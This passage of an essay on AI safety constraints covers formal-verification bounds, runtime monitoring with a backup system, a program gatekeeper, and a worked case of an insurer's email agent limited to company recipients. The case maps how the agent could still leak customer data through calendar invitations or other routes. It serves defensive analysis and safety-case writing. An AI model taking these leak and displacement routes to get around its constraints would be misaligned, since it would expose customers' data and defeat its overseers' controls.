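Errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a policy is safe for *n* steps in the model, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

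(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Ammann and the original paper recommend verifying shorter periods and monitoring the system in use, with a simpler backup system that takes over when observations no longer match the model. The monitor has to detect the error before the harm occurs, which is easier for an overheating part than for bad advice.

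More recent work makes narrower claims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs for the infrastructure around models, such as access controls and limits on moving data out of a system. Such proofs can eliminate whole classes of security flaws at once, and AI coding agents may make them practical enough for wide use.

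Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides from a program's code whether it may run. One example program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and had not been proved. As with the filters that Amer and colleagues studied, Pérez-Acle shows that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without approving any unsafe ones. In simulations, random programs rarely caused this difficulty, but an adversary could write one that does.

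However, the gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it does not have to judge every program. If a company's agent has to produce twenty kinds of report, the company can approve twenty scripts and reject everything else, including many harmless programs.

### Five questions about a constraint

Even with a perfect proof, an operator has to decide how much protection a constraint gives. A constraint is adequate for a stated use if it reduces the harm by as much as the operator relies on it to. Five questions help to establish this:

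1. Which hazards does the stated property cover?
2. Which bridging assumptions does it need?
3. Does the situation it was written for ever arise, in use or in a test?
4. Where does blocked behaviour go?
5. Does the system record the constraint's interventions?

Answering the question about hazards requires a list of them. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, starts with the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts then work out which hazards could lead to those losses, which control actions could cause the hazards, and which constraints would prevent those actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a tool in which a language model helps with this work. For every control action, the tool creates a blank entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not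 apply, so it cannot skip one, but it can still fill one in badly.

The question about blocked behaviour applies to relief valves too. The steam has to go somewhere, so engineers pipe it away from people.

### An email agent that writes only to colleagues

Suppose an insurance company has an agent that sorts claims and emails employees about them. To keep customer data confidential, the email tool rejects any message with a recipient outside the company's domain. A team identifies 40 ways the agent could leak data and estimates how many leaks a year to expect without the constraint. For simplicity, suppose every leak does equal harm.

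| Effect of the constraint | Ways to leak | Example | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 22 | The agent mistypes an address and writes to a stranger | 15 |
| Excluded if company addresses deliver mail only to employees | 6 | A company mailing list has outside members | 5 |
| Untouched | 12 | The agent puts a claim in a calendar invitation to an outsider | 80 |

The constraint excludes 22 of the 40 ways to leak (55%), or 28 (70%) if the assumption about company addresses is true. But the remaining 12 ways account for 80% of the expected leaks, so the constraint can reduce the total by at most 20%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a count of ways to leak doesn't measure either one.

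The count also depends on how finely the team divides the list. If the team split "mistypes an address" into eleven kinds of typing error, the constraint would exclude 32 of 50 ways, or 64%, without preventing any additional leaks.

Displacement could reduce the benefit further. If 8 of the 20 blocked leaks moved to calendar invitations, the total would fall only from 100 to 88. The estimates may also be wrong, and the agent may have ways to leak data that nobody on the team has thought of.

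The team can test the constraint by giving the agent a claim that asks for a reply to an outside address and checking that the tool rejects the message. It can test the assumption by sending a harmless message to every mailing list and checking whether any copies arrive outside the company.

The log of rejected messages needs protection because it contains customer data. Tetteh and colleagues designed their tool to store only a hash of each prompt and reply by default, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes without containing the text. A hash would not be enough for the insurer, whose staff have to read rejected messages to tell a typing error from an attack. The insurer could keep the text for a month and let only the security team read it. It could also copy how the tool handles exceptions. An engineer can send out a report that failed the tool's checks only after giving a written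 reason, which the tool records.

The team can also use the table to choose its next step. If calendar invitations account for 50 of the 80 remaining leaks, applying the same recipient check to the calendar would prevent more than twice as many leaks as the email check does. Better still, the team could ask whether the agent needs all the customer data it can read. Removing a medical diagnosis that the agent does not use would stop the agent from leaking it by any route.

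### What to claim in a safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI models use the name but little of the method. Developers typically write them after building a model, to justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, a safety case covers engineering decisions made throughout development. Aircraft are safe because of those decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Without such a history, a safety case may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

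Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published framework that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. The insurer could make the same mistake. A log of 10,000 rejected messages is evidence that the email check works, but the insurer needs a further argument to show that customer data is safe. An overstated claim leaves out that argument:

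> Customer data is confidential because the agent can write only to company addresses.

An accurate claim is longer:

The email tool rejects every message with a recipient outside the company's domain, whatever the model writes. This rule blocks 22 of the 40 ways the team has identified for the agent to leak customer data. It blocks six more as long as company addresses deliver mail only to employees, which the IT department checks every week. It does not affect the other 12, which cause an estimated 80% of expected leaks. The rule therefore reduces expected leaks by at most 20%, and by less if blocked data leaves by another route. Testers try to email an outside address every week, and the security team reads every rejected message.

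Under the accurate claim, at least 80 leaks a year are still expected, so the claim alone cannot show that the agent is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers deal with such *residual risk*. The engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally document what remains so that a named person can accept it or pay for more protection. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets that person stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The insurer has not reached that point, because it could prevent another 50 leaks a year by adding a cheap check to the calendar.

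A safety case also has to change with the system. If the insurer later lets the agent post to a customer website, the email check will still work, but the list of 40 ways to leak data will be out of date.
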